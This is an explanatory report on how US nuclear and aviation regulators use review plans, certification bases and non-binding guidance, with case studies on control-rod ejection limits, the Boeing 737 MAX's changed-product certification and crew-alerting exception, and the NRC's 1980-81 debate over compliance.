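The NRC published the first edition of the Standard Review Plan in 1975 as NUREG-75/087 and a thorough revision in July 1981 as NUREG-0800, the number it still has. According to a 1996 draft of the plan's introduction, the staff wanted the 1981 revision to identify the regulations behind each topic more completely, explain more fully how a reviewer establishes compliance, and add positions adopted since the first edition, including those that followed Three Mile Island.

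The next revision took much longer. The NRC began an update program in 1991 and issued drafts in 1996, but the version history in its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* shows no final revision of the introduction until March 2007. By then, companies were preparing the first combined license applications, and the NRC received one that September. The 1996 draft had proposed handling such delays by publishing a yearly list of additional issues for reviewers to consider until the text was updated.

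The plan now has 19 chapters. The staff revise its sections separately, so some are much older than others. The plan was still in use in late 2026, although an executive order in May 2025 had directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and guidance.

### The rod ejection section

Section 15.4.8 of the plan covers an accident in which a control rod shoots out of the core of a pressurized-water reactor. The rods enter through the top of the reactor vessel, and each has a drive mechanism inside a metal housing. If a housing broke, the pressure in the vessel could eject the rod in about a tenth of a second. Power would surge in the surrounding fuel until the hotter fuel absorbed enough neutrons to damp the chain reaction. The surge is too brief for much heat to escape, so engineers measure its severity by the energy stored in the fuel, in calories per gram.

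Like the plan's other sections, this one begins with the areas of review. These include the reactor's condition before the accident, the ejected rod's effect on the chain reaction, the computer codes, and the calculated fuel energy, coolant pressure and radiation dose.

The acceptance criteria come next, starting with the regulation the applicant must satisfy. For this accident, the main one is General Design Criterion 28, one of the broad design requirements in an appendix to 10 CFR Part 50. It allows no more than "limited local yielding" of the reactor's pressure boundary and no disturbance of the core that would significantly impair cooling. It gives no numerical limit for fuel energy, but the AEC set one in Regulatory Guide 1.77, issued in 1974. The limit is 280 calories per gram, averaged across the radius of the pellet, at any point along any fuel rod.

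Later editions also give a technical rationale explaining why a regulation applies to the topic. In the first edition, the "technical bases" were mostly references to guides, industry codes and staff positions. Fuel energy is limited because an overheated rod can burst and throw hot fuel into the water, which may then flash to steam violently enough to damage the core.

The review procedures list the reviewer's steps in order. For rod ejection, these include checking that the applicant analysed the accident at low and full power, and with fresh and used fuel, because the worst case is not obvious in advance. On some topics the reviewer only confirms that the applicant used the right industry code, while on others the staff may run their own calculations. The evaluation findings then give model wording for the conclusion, which the staff publish in the safety evaluation report if the evidence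 supports it.

### How the fuel-energy limit fell

The limit of 280 calories per gram came from experiments in Idaho, mostly in the 1960s, in which researchers exposed short fuel rods to bursts of power. Damage was minor below about 300 calories per gram, and the AEC set its limit slightly lower. Most of the rods were new or lightly used.

Researchers who reexamined the data in 1980 found that the limit was based on the wrong quantity. The original experimenters had reported the total energy deposited in the fuel, but applicants were calculating the fuel's peak energy content and comparing that with 280 calories per gram. The peak is lower than the total because some of the energy escapes before the peak and some arrives after it. A deposit of 280 calories per gram produces a peak of only about 230, so the limit was more than 20% too lenient. Like the 17% oxidation limit, the number was meaningful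 only for the quantity that the experimenters had measured. The NRC nevertheless kept 280 in the 1981 edition.

Tests on high-burnup fuel raised a more serious problem. In November 1993, a used rod in the French CABRI test reactor failed and released fuel at about 30 calories per gram, roughly a ninth of the limit. The following year, a used rod in a Japanese test reactor failed at about 60 calories per gram. As the pellets heat up, they expand against the cladding, which can crack if corrosion and absorbed hydrogen have made it brittle. Researchers disputed how representative the French rod was because its oxide layer had flaked off in places, but later tests confirmed that high-burnup rods can fail far below the old limit.

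The NRC did not order plants to shut down or reduce power. It argued that although the regulatory guide overstated the fuel's strength, it also overstated the accident's severity, because more realistic three-dimensional calculations predicted energies well below 100 calories per gram. In the 2007 edition, the staff introduced interim criteria for new applications, which lowered the limit for keeping the core coolable to 230 calories per gram and prohibited fuel melting.

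The staff also set lower thresholds at which an applicant must count a rod as failed when calculating the radiation dose. For an accident starting near zero power, the threshold is 170 calories per gram, or 150 if the gas pressure inside the rod exceeds that of the coolant. Another threshold, for the increase in fuel energy during the accident, starts at 150 calories per gram and falls by half or more as the cladding corrodes. In 2020, a new regulatory guide made similar limits permanent and tied the limit on energy increase to the hydrogen in the cladding.

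It thus took 27 years to correct a known error in the criterion and more than 13 to respond to the French test. The delay was tolerable because of the margin in the accident calculations, but the criterion did not guarantee that margin.

### The 2026 proposal on General Design Criterion 28

The energy limits apply only to the accidents that an applicant analyses. General Design Criterion 28 currently lists rod ejection, unless the design positively prevents it, and rod dropout, the equivalent accident in a boiling-water reactor. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed deleting both. Applicants would instead consider the largest and fastest increase in the chain reaction that could result from "a failure or malfunction of the reactivity control systems". Ruptured steam lines and sudden inflows of cold water would stay on the list, and the two general limits on damage would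 not change.

For an ordinary pressurized-water reactor, much would depend on whether a broken rod housing counts as such a failure. The agency wants applicants to base their choice on "credible, realistic risks", and expects the change to remove unnecessary conservatism. An applicant that persuaded the staff to accept a milder accident would find the unchanged energy limits easier to meet. The main dispute would then be over how likely a housing is to break, rather than how much energy the fuel can withstand.

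The proposal would also let applicants justify a departure from any general design criterion in the application, without a separate exemption. The NRC says this would not change how it reviews the justification. However, reviewers would handle departures from these regulations much as they already handle departures from the review plan. The change was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a separate rule on using test data from government reactor projects. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the test-data rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the 2025 executive order.

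### Listing and resolving differences

The requirement to identify and justify departures from the plan dates from 1982 and is now in 10 CFR 50.34(h). NRC's *Guidance for Implementing Standard Review Plan Rule* (1982) applied it to power reactor applications docketed (formally accepted for review) after 17 May of that year. The guidance suggested a table that summarises each difference in design, analysis or procedure and cites the part of the safety analysis report that justifies it.

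The relevant edition is the one in effect six months before the NRC dockets the application. The earliest applications under the rule could not use an edition older than the one in effect on 17 May 1982. Part 52 has the same six-month rule for standard designs. The rule gives companies a fixed set of criteria while they finish an application. It also means that the plan provides equal treatment only among applicants using the same edition, so two identical plants may face different criteria if their owners apply a few years apart.

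Suppose a company has developed a more ductile cladding and wants to count fewer rods as failed than the plan's corrosion curve would require. It would list the difference and argue that its own curve still satisfies the underlying regulations, without having to show that the staff's curve was wrong. But some of the plan's criteria repeat a regulation. Justifying a difference from one of those is not enough, because the company would be asking to depart from the regulation itself.

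Unconvinced reviewers send written questions, known as requests for additional information. For the new cladding, they might ask how many irradiated samples the company had tested and whether the power bursts in the tests were as short as those in a real ejection. The company can supply more data, lower its curve or return to the plan's curve. Schroeder found that applicants often dropped their objections to such questions once they understood why the staff needed the information. He also warned that unfamiliar approaches could lengthen reviews.

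The staff record the outcome in the safety evaluation report. Under the 1996 draft introduction, the report identifies where the plant deviates from the plan and the basis for accepting each deviation. It also lists what the applicant changed during the review, what remains unresolved and which topics the reviewers emphasised. If the staff explained their reasoning, a later reader can find out why the NRC accepted an unusual design.

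### How uniform the reviews became

The plan made reviewers' questions more uniform, but there is less evidence that it made their findings more uniform. A direct test would compare the findings of two teams that reviewed the same application separately. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it concerns how reviewers wrote up their work.

In 2007 the NRC's inspector general audited the agency's reviews of applications to extend reactor licenses. The staff have a separate standard review plan for these applications. The auditors considered the process comprehensive overall but found that reviewers had not examined plants' operating experience consistently. Some staff reports also repeated the applicant's wording almost exactly, which made it hard to tell what the reviewers had checked for themselves. A standard plan with model conclusions may encourage such copying, because a reviewer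 can fill in every heading without showing much independent work.

The plan also lets reviewers judge how deeply to review each application. Schroeder told the industry that his staff did not expect to perform every step for every application, and the NRC repeated this in 1996. If a feature closely resembles one on an earlier plant, or if the staff have already reviewed it with its manufacturer, they can focus on other things. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it relies on someone noticing when a familiar feature has changed in an important way.

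### Designs that did not fit

The Standard Review Plan was based on the applications then under review, nearly all for large water-cooled reactors. Schroeder said in 1974 that reviewers would adapt the plans for other types "where applicable", and the 1996 draft used almost the same words. Developers of smaller and more novel reactors complained that this left them guessing which criteria applied and spending money to justify differences unrelated to safety.

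Rod ejection is a good example. Babcock & Wilcox put the rod drives of its small mPower reactor inside the vessel, so no external housing could fail and eject a rod. A reactor cooled by molten salt near atmospheric pressure has little pressure to drive a rod out. But its chain reaction may be able to speed up suddenly in other ways, which a reviewer working only from the list for water-cooled reactors could miss.

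The NRC adapted the plan to small water-cooled reactors through design-specific review standards, each of which the staff prepare for one design before the company applies. They wrote one for mPower and another for NuScale, a reactor made up of small modules. In January 2014 the agency added a second part, for small modular reactors, to the plan's introduction. In April 2017 it issued a table for the NuScale review that sorts the plan's sections into those that reviewers should use unchanged, modify, replace or leave out.

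This gives the company early notice of the criteria, and staff can look for hazards specific to the design before they face a deadline. But staff have to do much of the thinking before they have a complete application, and the effort is largely wasted if the project fails. Babcock & Wilcox cut back mPower in 2014, and its developers later abandoned it.

The plan is less suited to reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water, and their applicants do not have to compare their designs with it. Since 2020, developers of these reactors have been able to follow a separate guide, which uses the likelihood and consequences of accidents to decide which accidents and equipment matter most. Under the July 2026 proposal, any Part 50 or Part 52 applicant that offered alternative acceptance criteria would have to show an equivalent level of safety, have a panel of people who know the design evaluate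 the criteria, and monitor whether the criteria remain valid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would record the alternatives it approved and its reasons, so that later applicants could use those alternatives too.

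## The certification basis of an aircraft

Reactor applicants work from a fixed edition of the Standard Review Plan. Aircraft manufacturers similarly work from a certification basis, which specifies the version, or amendment level, of each binding rule a design must meet. Two airliners on sale in the same year can have very different bases, depending on when their makers applied for certification and whether either design is based on an older one.

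### The date of application

An aircraft's certification basis starts with section 21.17 of 14 CFR. The current text in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires a new aircraft to meet the requirements in effect on the day the company applies for a type certificate. If the FAA tightens a rule later, the company usually does not have to comply with the change. It may choose to follow the newer version, but then it must also follow any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related. A few requirements, such as those on noise, have their own timing.

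An application for a transport aircraft is valid for five years, and an application for any other type is valid for three. The FAA can approve a longer period if the company shows, when it applies, that the product needs more time.

Suppose a company applies for an airliner certificate on 1 March 2020 and is not ready to receive it until 1 September 2027. It can file a new application and meet the rules in effect on the new application date. Or it can extend the old application and meet the rules in effect on a date it chooses, no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. The earliest date it could choose is 1 September 2022, so any requirement that took effect between the original application and that date now applies to the design. Each further month of delay makes the earliest date a month later.

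### Issue papers and the data sheet

The application date determines most of the certification basis for a new design. The company and the FAA have more to argue about when a design is modified, and they use an issue paper called the G-1 to do it. FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an order to agency staff, describes the G-1 as a record of the applicant's proposal and the decisions made on it. The G-1 should list each changed or affected area of the aircraft, the applicable regulations and amendment levels, and whether the FAA accepts the applicant's reasons for using an older rule. A company that offers to meet all the latest requirements doesn't need a G-1.

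The FAA publishes the certification basis in the type certificate data sheet, a public document that also lists the aircraft's main limits. The data sheet doesn't explain the reasoning behind the basis, and even the basis itself can be hard to interpret. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked specialists from ten aviation authorities and NASA to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) described the certification basis as the product of negotiation and found that the FAA had not documented the results consistently. For example, the data sheet did not always make clear whether the whole aircraft met a rule or only the part that Boeing had changed.

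### The changed product rule

Manufacturers modify their aircraft for decades, and a full certification for every modification would be wasteful. Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which requirements a modified design must meet. The FAA first decides whether the change is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation" of the aircraft's compliance. If so, section 21.19 requires a new type certificate. Otherwise the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing one.

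An amended design starts from the same principle as a new one. According to the eCFR text of section 21.101, the change and the areas it affects must comply with the rules in effect on the date of the application to make the change. The five-year limit applies here too. The company may use an older version of a rule in any of these cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area, system or component in question.
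- The change does affect it, but meeting the newer rule would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the newer rule would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. In other cases the FAA decides whether the change is significant. It must consider the change together with earlier ones, so that a company cannot transform an aircraft through a series of small changes. Even when an exception applies, the company cannot use an older version of a rule than the one already in its type certificate. The FAA can add a special condition, a requirement written for one design, if a novel feature falls outside the existing rules.

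Impracticality is the most contentious exception. FAA guidance lets an applicant argue that the cost of compliance is out of proportion to the safety gained. Updating one part of an aircraft usually costs more the older the design is, because the new part has to work with everything around it. An exception can therefore be easier to justify for an old design than for a recent one, even though the old design is further from the current standard.

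The FAA narrowed the wording of the rule while the MAX was in development. The earlier text required the applicant to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, which took effect in February 2013, limited this requirement to the change and the areas it affects. The agency said this had always been its intent and practice.

### A 1967 type with 2012 engines

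The FAA first certified the 737 in December 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing came to build the MAX. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft until 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion.

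The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. It also lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. These changes made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this.

Boeing's application date was 30 June 2012. Its G-1 issue paper listed 201 "significant changes" from the previous model, the 737 NG: 56 to the airframe, 94 to systems, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload equipment. The paper mentioned MCAS briefly, as one of several software changes. The FAA certified the first MAX model on 8 March 2017, less than four months before the five years ran out.

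The resulting basis mixed rules from 1967, 2012 and many of the years between, plus a few later amendments that Boeing had chosen to meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that nobody at the FAA had doubted that the MAX could be certified as a derivative. The review criticised the rule itself, under which Boeing had presented its changes one by one, each with the regulations that applied to it, and had done several of its risk analyses one change at a time. Nothing in the process required anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft.

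The sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, for example, fell outside "the change and areas affected by the change" because Boeing had not changed them from the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS relied on their readings, and faulty readings appeared to have triggered it in both crashes. The reviewers recommended extending the process to areas that affect a change.

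They also found that the rule poorly defined key terms such as "affect" and "materially". FAA guidance on when a change requires a new certificate focused on large structural changes and left out changes to software or the crew's role. No test existed for deciding when an old design could no longer accommodate modern safety requirements.

### The crew-alerting exception

The rule on crew alerts, section 25.1322, shows how finely the FAA and an applicant can divide a requirement. The version in effect when Boeing applied, which the FAA adopted in 2010, sorts alerts by urgency. Warnings call for immediate action, cautions for immediate awareness and later action, and advisories for awareness and possibly later action. Warnings and cautions must get the pilots' attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must minimise false and nuisance alerts.

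Boeing's other airliners have a central system that displays alerts as text messages in order of urgency. The 737 relies mainly on lights and separate warnings, so pilots have to do more of the sorting. Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical, and the FAA accepted an exception.

The reviewers found that the MAX met the 2010 provisions on the general quality of alerts, on warnings, on ranking alerts of the same grade and on the use of colour. It met two more, on cautions and on silencing alerts, under the heading "additional design requirements and conditions", a term that the FAA's guidance does not define. Neither group includes the provisions on advisories, on alerting pilots through two senses, or on false and nuisance alerts. The reviewers wrote that working this out took "significant review and background knowledge", and recommended that the data sheet state it plainly.

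In December 2020, Congress prohibited the FAA from certifying any transport aircraft after 27 December 2022 unless its crew-alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. Boeing still had two MAX models awaiting approval, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, and neither was going to meet the deadline.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, sided with Boeing on this point. According to Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck*, the union's experts told lawmakers privately that giving Boeing more time was less risky than enforcing the deadline. Pilots at some airlines would fly several MAX models and would have to switch between two sets of habits if the alerts differed.

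In December 2022, Congress amended the prohibition, now in section 44744 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, so that it no longer covers applications submitted before 27 December 2020. This exempted both models. In return, Congress required two improvements across the MAX family. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) identifies them as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which gives the aircraft another source of angle-of-attack data, and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. The second partly compensates for the exception, since pilots can now silence a false warning that would otherwise distract them throughout an emergency. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that Boeing has to pay for the upgrades.

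The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight. The FAA (2026) said it had first required updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October (Ryan, 2026), and Boeing expected to begin deliveries within months. The MAX 10's approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have both improvements before the FAA will issue its airworthiness certificate, and from October 2029 nobody may operate a MAX without them.

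### Whether old designs should keep old rules

There is a strong case for keeping the rules fixed while a company develops an aircraft. Engineers settle the structure and the main systems years before the first flight. If every new amendment applied until the day of certification, the company might have to redesign finished parts and repeat tests, and would have good reason to oppose each amendment. The five-year limit keeps the loss of safety modest, because the version of the rules applied to a new airliner is normally no more than five years old when the FAA certifies it.

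No such limit applies to the parts of a derivative that the change does not affect. Some of the MAX's requirements were 45 years old when Boeing applied to certify it, and a later derivative could be certified to them again.

The usual defence is that an old design has a long service record, which a new one lacks. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organisation, studied derivatives for the FAA after Congress proposed restricting them. It found no evidence that they had been less safe than aircraft with new certificates, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques*. It estimated that a full new certification would add about $750 million to the cost of a derivative, and concluded that the safety benefit did not justify the expense.

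MITRE's finding is a good reason not to require new certificates for all derivatives, but it is weaker evidence that any particular old rule is good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at one per 2.5 to 3 million flights. With so few accidents, a comparison of safety records could easily miss a real difference between two groups of aircraft, and it is of little use for judging a single feature such as crew alerts.

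The pilots' argument for common cockpits is sound, but it supports changing the whole family together rather than leaving it unchanged. Congress did this in 2022 by requiring the two improvements and setting a deadline for retrofitting them. The amended law gives Boeing time without making the exception permanent, at least for those two features. Congress acted only after two crashes, and the changed product rule still does not require the FAA to revisit an exception it has granted.

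### Aircraft that fit no category

The FAA has no suitable set of standards for some aircraft designs. For these "special classes", section 21.17(b) applies, and the FAA can select whatever it finds appropriate from its standards for aeroplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers, or write criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety.

Joby Aviation's JAS4-1 is an electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers. Its six propellers point upwards for take-off and landing and tilt forward for cruising, when a wing supports the aircraft. Joby applied in 2018, and at first the FAA planned to certify the aircraft as a small aeroplane with special conditions. In 2022 the agency decided to treat it and similar designs as a special class called powered-lift. It published proposed criteria for the JAS4-1 that November, invited comments, and issued the final version in March 2024.

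Most of the criteria are adapted from the standards for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with new provisions for electric motors. They also had to address how the JAS4-1 would make a controlled emergency landing if it no longer had enough power to continue safely. Without power, an aircraft hovering on small propellers cannot glide like an aeroplane, or descend like a helicopter with its rotor turning freely in the air flowing through it.

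Section 21.17(b) let the FAA fit the criteria to the aircraft, and publishing the draft criteria allowed competitors and foreign regulators to object before the FAA made them final. But Joby had to design much of the aircraft before it knew the exact criteria. The FAA issued them more than five years after Joby applied, while the normal limit for completing the entire certification of such an aircraft is three years.

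Writing separate criteria for every company would also risk treating similar aircraft differently. In July 2025 the FAA issued an advisory circular with a common set of criteria for small battery-powered aircraft of this kind. An applicant can start from these criteria and negotiate only where they do not fit its design.

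## Guidance that is optional in law and usually followed

Air taxi companies do not have to use the FAA's common criteria, because the criteria are in an advisory circular, which is not legally binding. The NRC's regulatory guides and Standard Review Plan are not binding either. Companies usually follow these documents anyway, because each describes a method the agency already accepts for meeting a regulation. A company that prefers another method has to persuade the agency that it also meets the regulation.

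### What the documents promise

NRC guidance carries a disclaimer, which in *Standard Review Plan 10.4.4 Turbine Bypass System* (2007) reads "compliance with it is not required". Yet the same document's closing instructions state that new license applicants "will be required to comply with the provisions of this revision". The disclaimer states the law correctly. The closing instruction is probably careless drafting, but it shows how easily staff come to treat their own methods as requirements.

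FAA circulars typically describe "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. Many add that an applicant who chooses the circular's method must follow it in all important respects, which stops a company from using only the convenient parts.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which are also optional but carry a presumption of compliance. Under the EU's rules for airlines, for example, an operator that follows the acceptable means has met the related requirements, and its national authority must accept this. An operator that prefers an alternative must describe it to the authority, show that it satisfies the rule and wait for approval. The presumption gives operators legal certainty and helps keep about thirty national authorities from interpreting the same rule differently.

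American guidance gives applicants less assurance of approval. NRC or FAA staff would have to explain why they rejected a method their own agency had published, but following the method does not guarantee approval, because both agencies can still act on hazards the rules do not cover.

### Following the guidance or departing from it

A reactor applicant has to prove that its plant meets the regulations, whichever method it uses. An applicant that follows a regulatory guide can cite it, and the reviewer mainly checks that the applicant used the guide's method correctly. If it uses another method, it also has to show that the method is sound. Following guidance also helps if opponents challenge the application at a hearing. In a 2005 case involving Yankee Atomic Electric, the commissioners held that staff guidance lacks the force of law but deserves "special weight".

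Guidance is also easier to navigate than the regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of a station blackout, the loss of electrical power that was the major problem at Fukushima in 2011. One section of the review plan lists the four regulatory provisions that apply and the guide that describes an accepted method.

No rule sets how much extra review an alternative gets. Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told the commissioners in 1980 that many alternatives to the guides were acceptable and that considering one "just takes more of the reviewer's time". According to the NRC's *Discussion of Commission Program to Review Operating License Applications* (1980), a meeting transcript with related memos, Denton thought the staff might examine 15 to 25 differences from the review plan if an applicant listed 70.

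The NRC accepted an alternative to its guidance on leaking steam valves. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the core goes straight to the turbine through pipes. Valves close these pipes in an accident, but they leak slightly, and the steam may be radioactive. A regulatory guide from the 1970s describes a dedicated system for controlling the leakage. Designers of later plants wanted to leave this system out and let the leaked steam flow through ordinary pipes, including the turbine bypass lines, into the condenser, where much of the radioactive material would decay or stick to metal surfaces.

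However, those bypass lines were not in the NRC's strictest class for earthquake resistance. The Commission approved a staff position on this in 1993. According to the NRC, the lines can stay in a lower class if the applicant shows by dynamic analysis that they would survive the plant's design earthquake, applies the agency's quality assurance requirements, and provides reliable power to the valves so that an operator could open the path even after one component failed.

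In aviation, a manufacturer proposes an alternative to the guidance in its certification plan. If the method is new or disputed, the FAA usually records the discussion in an issue paper. Boeing proposed a particularly large departure for the 777. Airlines could not fly a twin-engine aircraft more than an hour from an airport without FAA permission, and under a 1988 advisory circular the aircraft should build up a service record before the FAA extended the limit to three hours. Boeing wanted the three-hour limit from the first day of service. It offered design changes based on failures in earlier aircraft, a 3,000-cycle engine test and 1,000 simulated airline flights in place of the service record. The FAA set the terms in a special condition and approved the aircraft in May 1995, about a week before its first commercial flight.

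Both alternatives later became standard options. The conditions for the steam lines are now in the review plan, and in 2007 the FAA wrote an early-approval method like Boeing's into its regulations. Companies have another reason to follow existing guidance: the first to propose an alternative bears most of the expense of justifying it, and its competitors benefit.

### When guidance is a rule in disguise

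The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule can bind anyone. The act exempts interpretations of existing rules and general statements of policy, and most guidance is one or the other. Agencies like guidance because they can issue and revise it quickly, they can include detail that would be awkward in a regulation, and their staff can accept a better method without granting a formal exemption.

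In return, the agency's guidance lacks the force of law. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Federal Power Commission* (1974) that an agency applying a policy statement to a particular case must be ready to defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement. NRC staff therefore cannot reject an application merely because it departs from a guide. They must identify the regulation at issue and explain why the applicant has not shown that it complies. They can, however, refuse to begin reviewing an application that omits the list of differences from the review plan, because a regulation requires that list.

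The staff rarely need to reject a company's alternative method, because they can keep asking for more evidence. A company paying for an idle project may find it cheaper to adopt the staff's method than to keep defending its own.

Courts look at both what an agency calls its guidance and how the agency uses it. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the same court considered the Food and Drug Administration's limit of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a mould toxin, in corn. The agency called the limit a policy statement, but it had written that corn above the limit would count as adulterated, and it expected producers to obtain exceptions. The court ruled that the limit was a binding rule and that the agency should have taken comments first. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution that ended with a standard disclaimer,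 because the rest of the document read like a set of orders.

The NRC's disclaimer might therefore not be enough to defend the review plan if reviewers refused to consider alternatives. The NRC's record of accepting alternatives is a better defence.

### The NRC's argument of 1980–81

Although the plan was optional, the staff assumed that a plant that met it also met the regulations. After Three Mile Island, some commissioners began to doubt this. In May 1980 the Commission asked how much work it would take to document how each new plant complied with every current safety regulation, guide and staff position. Denton replied in June that it would take about two extra person-years per application from the staff and another two from the applicant. The staff's normal safety review took about 11.5 person-years. He also wrote that meeting the plan was "generally believed to constitute compliance",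 although nobody had checked this systematically.

The plan described existing practice but did not record how each criterion related to a regulation. Reviewers also examined only part of each application and, if that part was in order, inferred that the rest was too.

Commissioner Peter Bradford called the situation "a mess". He wrote in July that compliance was "a matter of inference by the staff rather than actual knowledge", and he did not see how the agency could responsibly let this continue.

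Denton answered that the records were poor but the reviews were sound. The staff had rechecked the plan and found that it cited all but one of the general design criteria. The exception concerned fractures in the containment, for which the plan required compliance with an industry code that covered the basic point. Denton added that the applicant had to ensure its plant met every rule, while the staff tested this by sampling, much as tax authorities audit returns. But his deputy, Edson Case, conceded in September that citing a criterion did not prove that the plan covered all of it.

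They also had to settle how certain the NRC must be before it issued a license. The general counsel had advised that the reviews gave "reasonable assurance" of compliance. But according to an NRC list of the findings needed for a license, reasonable assurance that a plant met all applicable requirements "is not enough". In August, Bradford was willing to accept the weaker wording for the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia if the Commission agreed to fix the plan and apply it to every plant, including those already running.

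Bradford's best evidence was that the NRC had repeatedly found problems at the plants, for example with seismic design and with equipment that had to work in an accident. He told his colleagues that they had reasonable assurance "of something very different from what actually exists". Matching the plan to the regulations would not have fixed all of these problems, since a plant can differ from its approved design. Denton thought owners needed enough expertise to check what their contractors delivered. But Bradford was right that the agency should test an assumption on which it based every license. Denton had estimated that the initial work on the staff's guidance would take only about three person-years.

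At a meeting on 8 September, the staff proposed that owners list and justify their differences from an updated plan and that reviewers check a sample. Case joked that lawyers would call the resulting conclusion "a rebuttable presumption". The chairman, John Ahearne, objected that owners would have to justify decisions the NRC itself had made when it excused older plants from newer guides. He also wanted to know whether the work on operating plants, which might take the staff 250 person-years, should come before the improvements ordered after Three Mile Island. Denton reported that utilities did not mind explaining how they complied but feared that the current criteria would become the only acceptable ones.

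The Commission met three more times that month, and the NRC then published a proposed rule on documenting differences. The staff also revised the plan, and the NRC wrote in a letter that the July 1981 edition resulted from an effort to make every section "congruent" with the regulations. The final rule, published in March 1982, covered only new applications, although Denton had expected the greatest benefit at older plants. In its instructions for applying the rule, the NRC said the plan's criteria defined methods the staff would accept. Meeting the plan was now better evidence of compliance than in 1980, but compliance was still only presumed.

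### Objections and replies

Critics of guidance object that it lets officials impose requirements nobody has voted on. In 1975 Ben Rusche, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, wrote in *Standard Review Plans for Safety Evaluations* that the plans were the "most definitive basis available" for the agency's view of an acceptable level of safety. He had the final say over substantive changes to the plans after senior staff reviewed them, and the commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, did not have to approve each change.

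Denton told the commissioners in 1980 that his staff probably used some unwritten practices to interpret the regulations. In aviation, the FAA and the manufacturer settle many methods in issue papers, which the agency generally does not publish because they contain commercial information. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the FAA holds different companies to the same standard.

The agencies can reply that they usually publish drafts of new guides and circulars for comment, even where the law does not require it. Guidance is also easier to correct than a regulation. The NRC tightened its limits for rod ejection through guidance in 2007 and 2020, while its draft rule on hydrogen in cladding never took effect.

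Guidance can go out of date even when it can be changed quickly. The US Department of Energy compiled the NRC's criteria for use at its own reactors and reported that many of the industry standards cited in the criteria had been revised or replaced, and that the publishers no longer issued most of the old versions (DOE, 1993). For example, the criteria cited a 1972 standard for loads on buildings that had a new edition in 1982. An applicant that used the newer edition might have had to justify it as a departure from the guidance.

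The case for guidance is strongest for technical methods that change with experience. It is weaker when a guidance document in effect decides how much risk is acceptable, because the commissioners or Congress should make that decision.

### Standards written by industry

In August 2017 the FAA moved much of the detail out of Part 23, its regulations for small aeroplanes, which cover those with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The old rule required a stall warning to begin at least 5 knots above the stalling speed, while the new rule requires a "clear and distinctive" warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall, and leaves the number to the means of compliance.

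Many of the numbers are now in standards from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Its committee on general aviation includes manufacturers, FAA staff and other regulators. A company can use a standard to show compliance only after the FAA accepts it. In 2018 the agency accepted a first group of 63 means of compliance based on ASTM standards, some with its own modifications. A company can also propose its own method or use the detailed requirements of the old Part 23.

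Section 23.2010 of 14 CFR requires every applicant to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, though no particular standard is compulsory. This is stricter than is usual with an advisory circular, because the regulation itself requires applicants to obtain acceptance.

The arrangement lets specialists update a test method without waiting for a new regulation, which matters for electric motors and other technology that the old rules were not written for. It also gives manufacturers a large role in writing the criteria for their own products. The FAA can limit that role by refusing a standard, but only if it has enough engineers of its own to recognise a weak one. Each new edition needs the same scrutiny, because a committee can relax a numerical criterion without any change to the regulation.

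## How failure severity sets the required probability

Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the worse the effects of a failure, the less likely it must be. The section applies this principle to nearly all of an airliner's systems because there are too many parts for the FAA to write a separate failure limit for each. The applicant grades the severity of the effects, and the grade determines both the probability limit and how much evidence the FAA expects.

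The section covers equipment such as autopilots, hydraulics and stall warnings. It does not cover airframe strength or how the aircraft handles, and other rules cover a few failures instead, such as an engine throwing off pieces of its rotor.

### The severity scale

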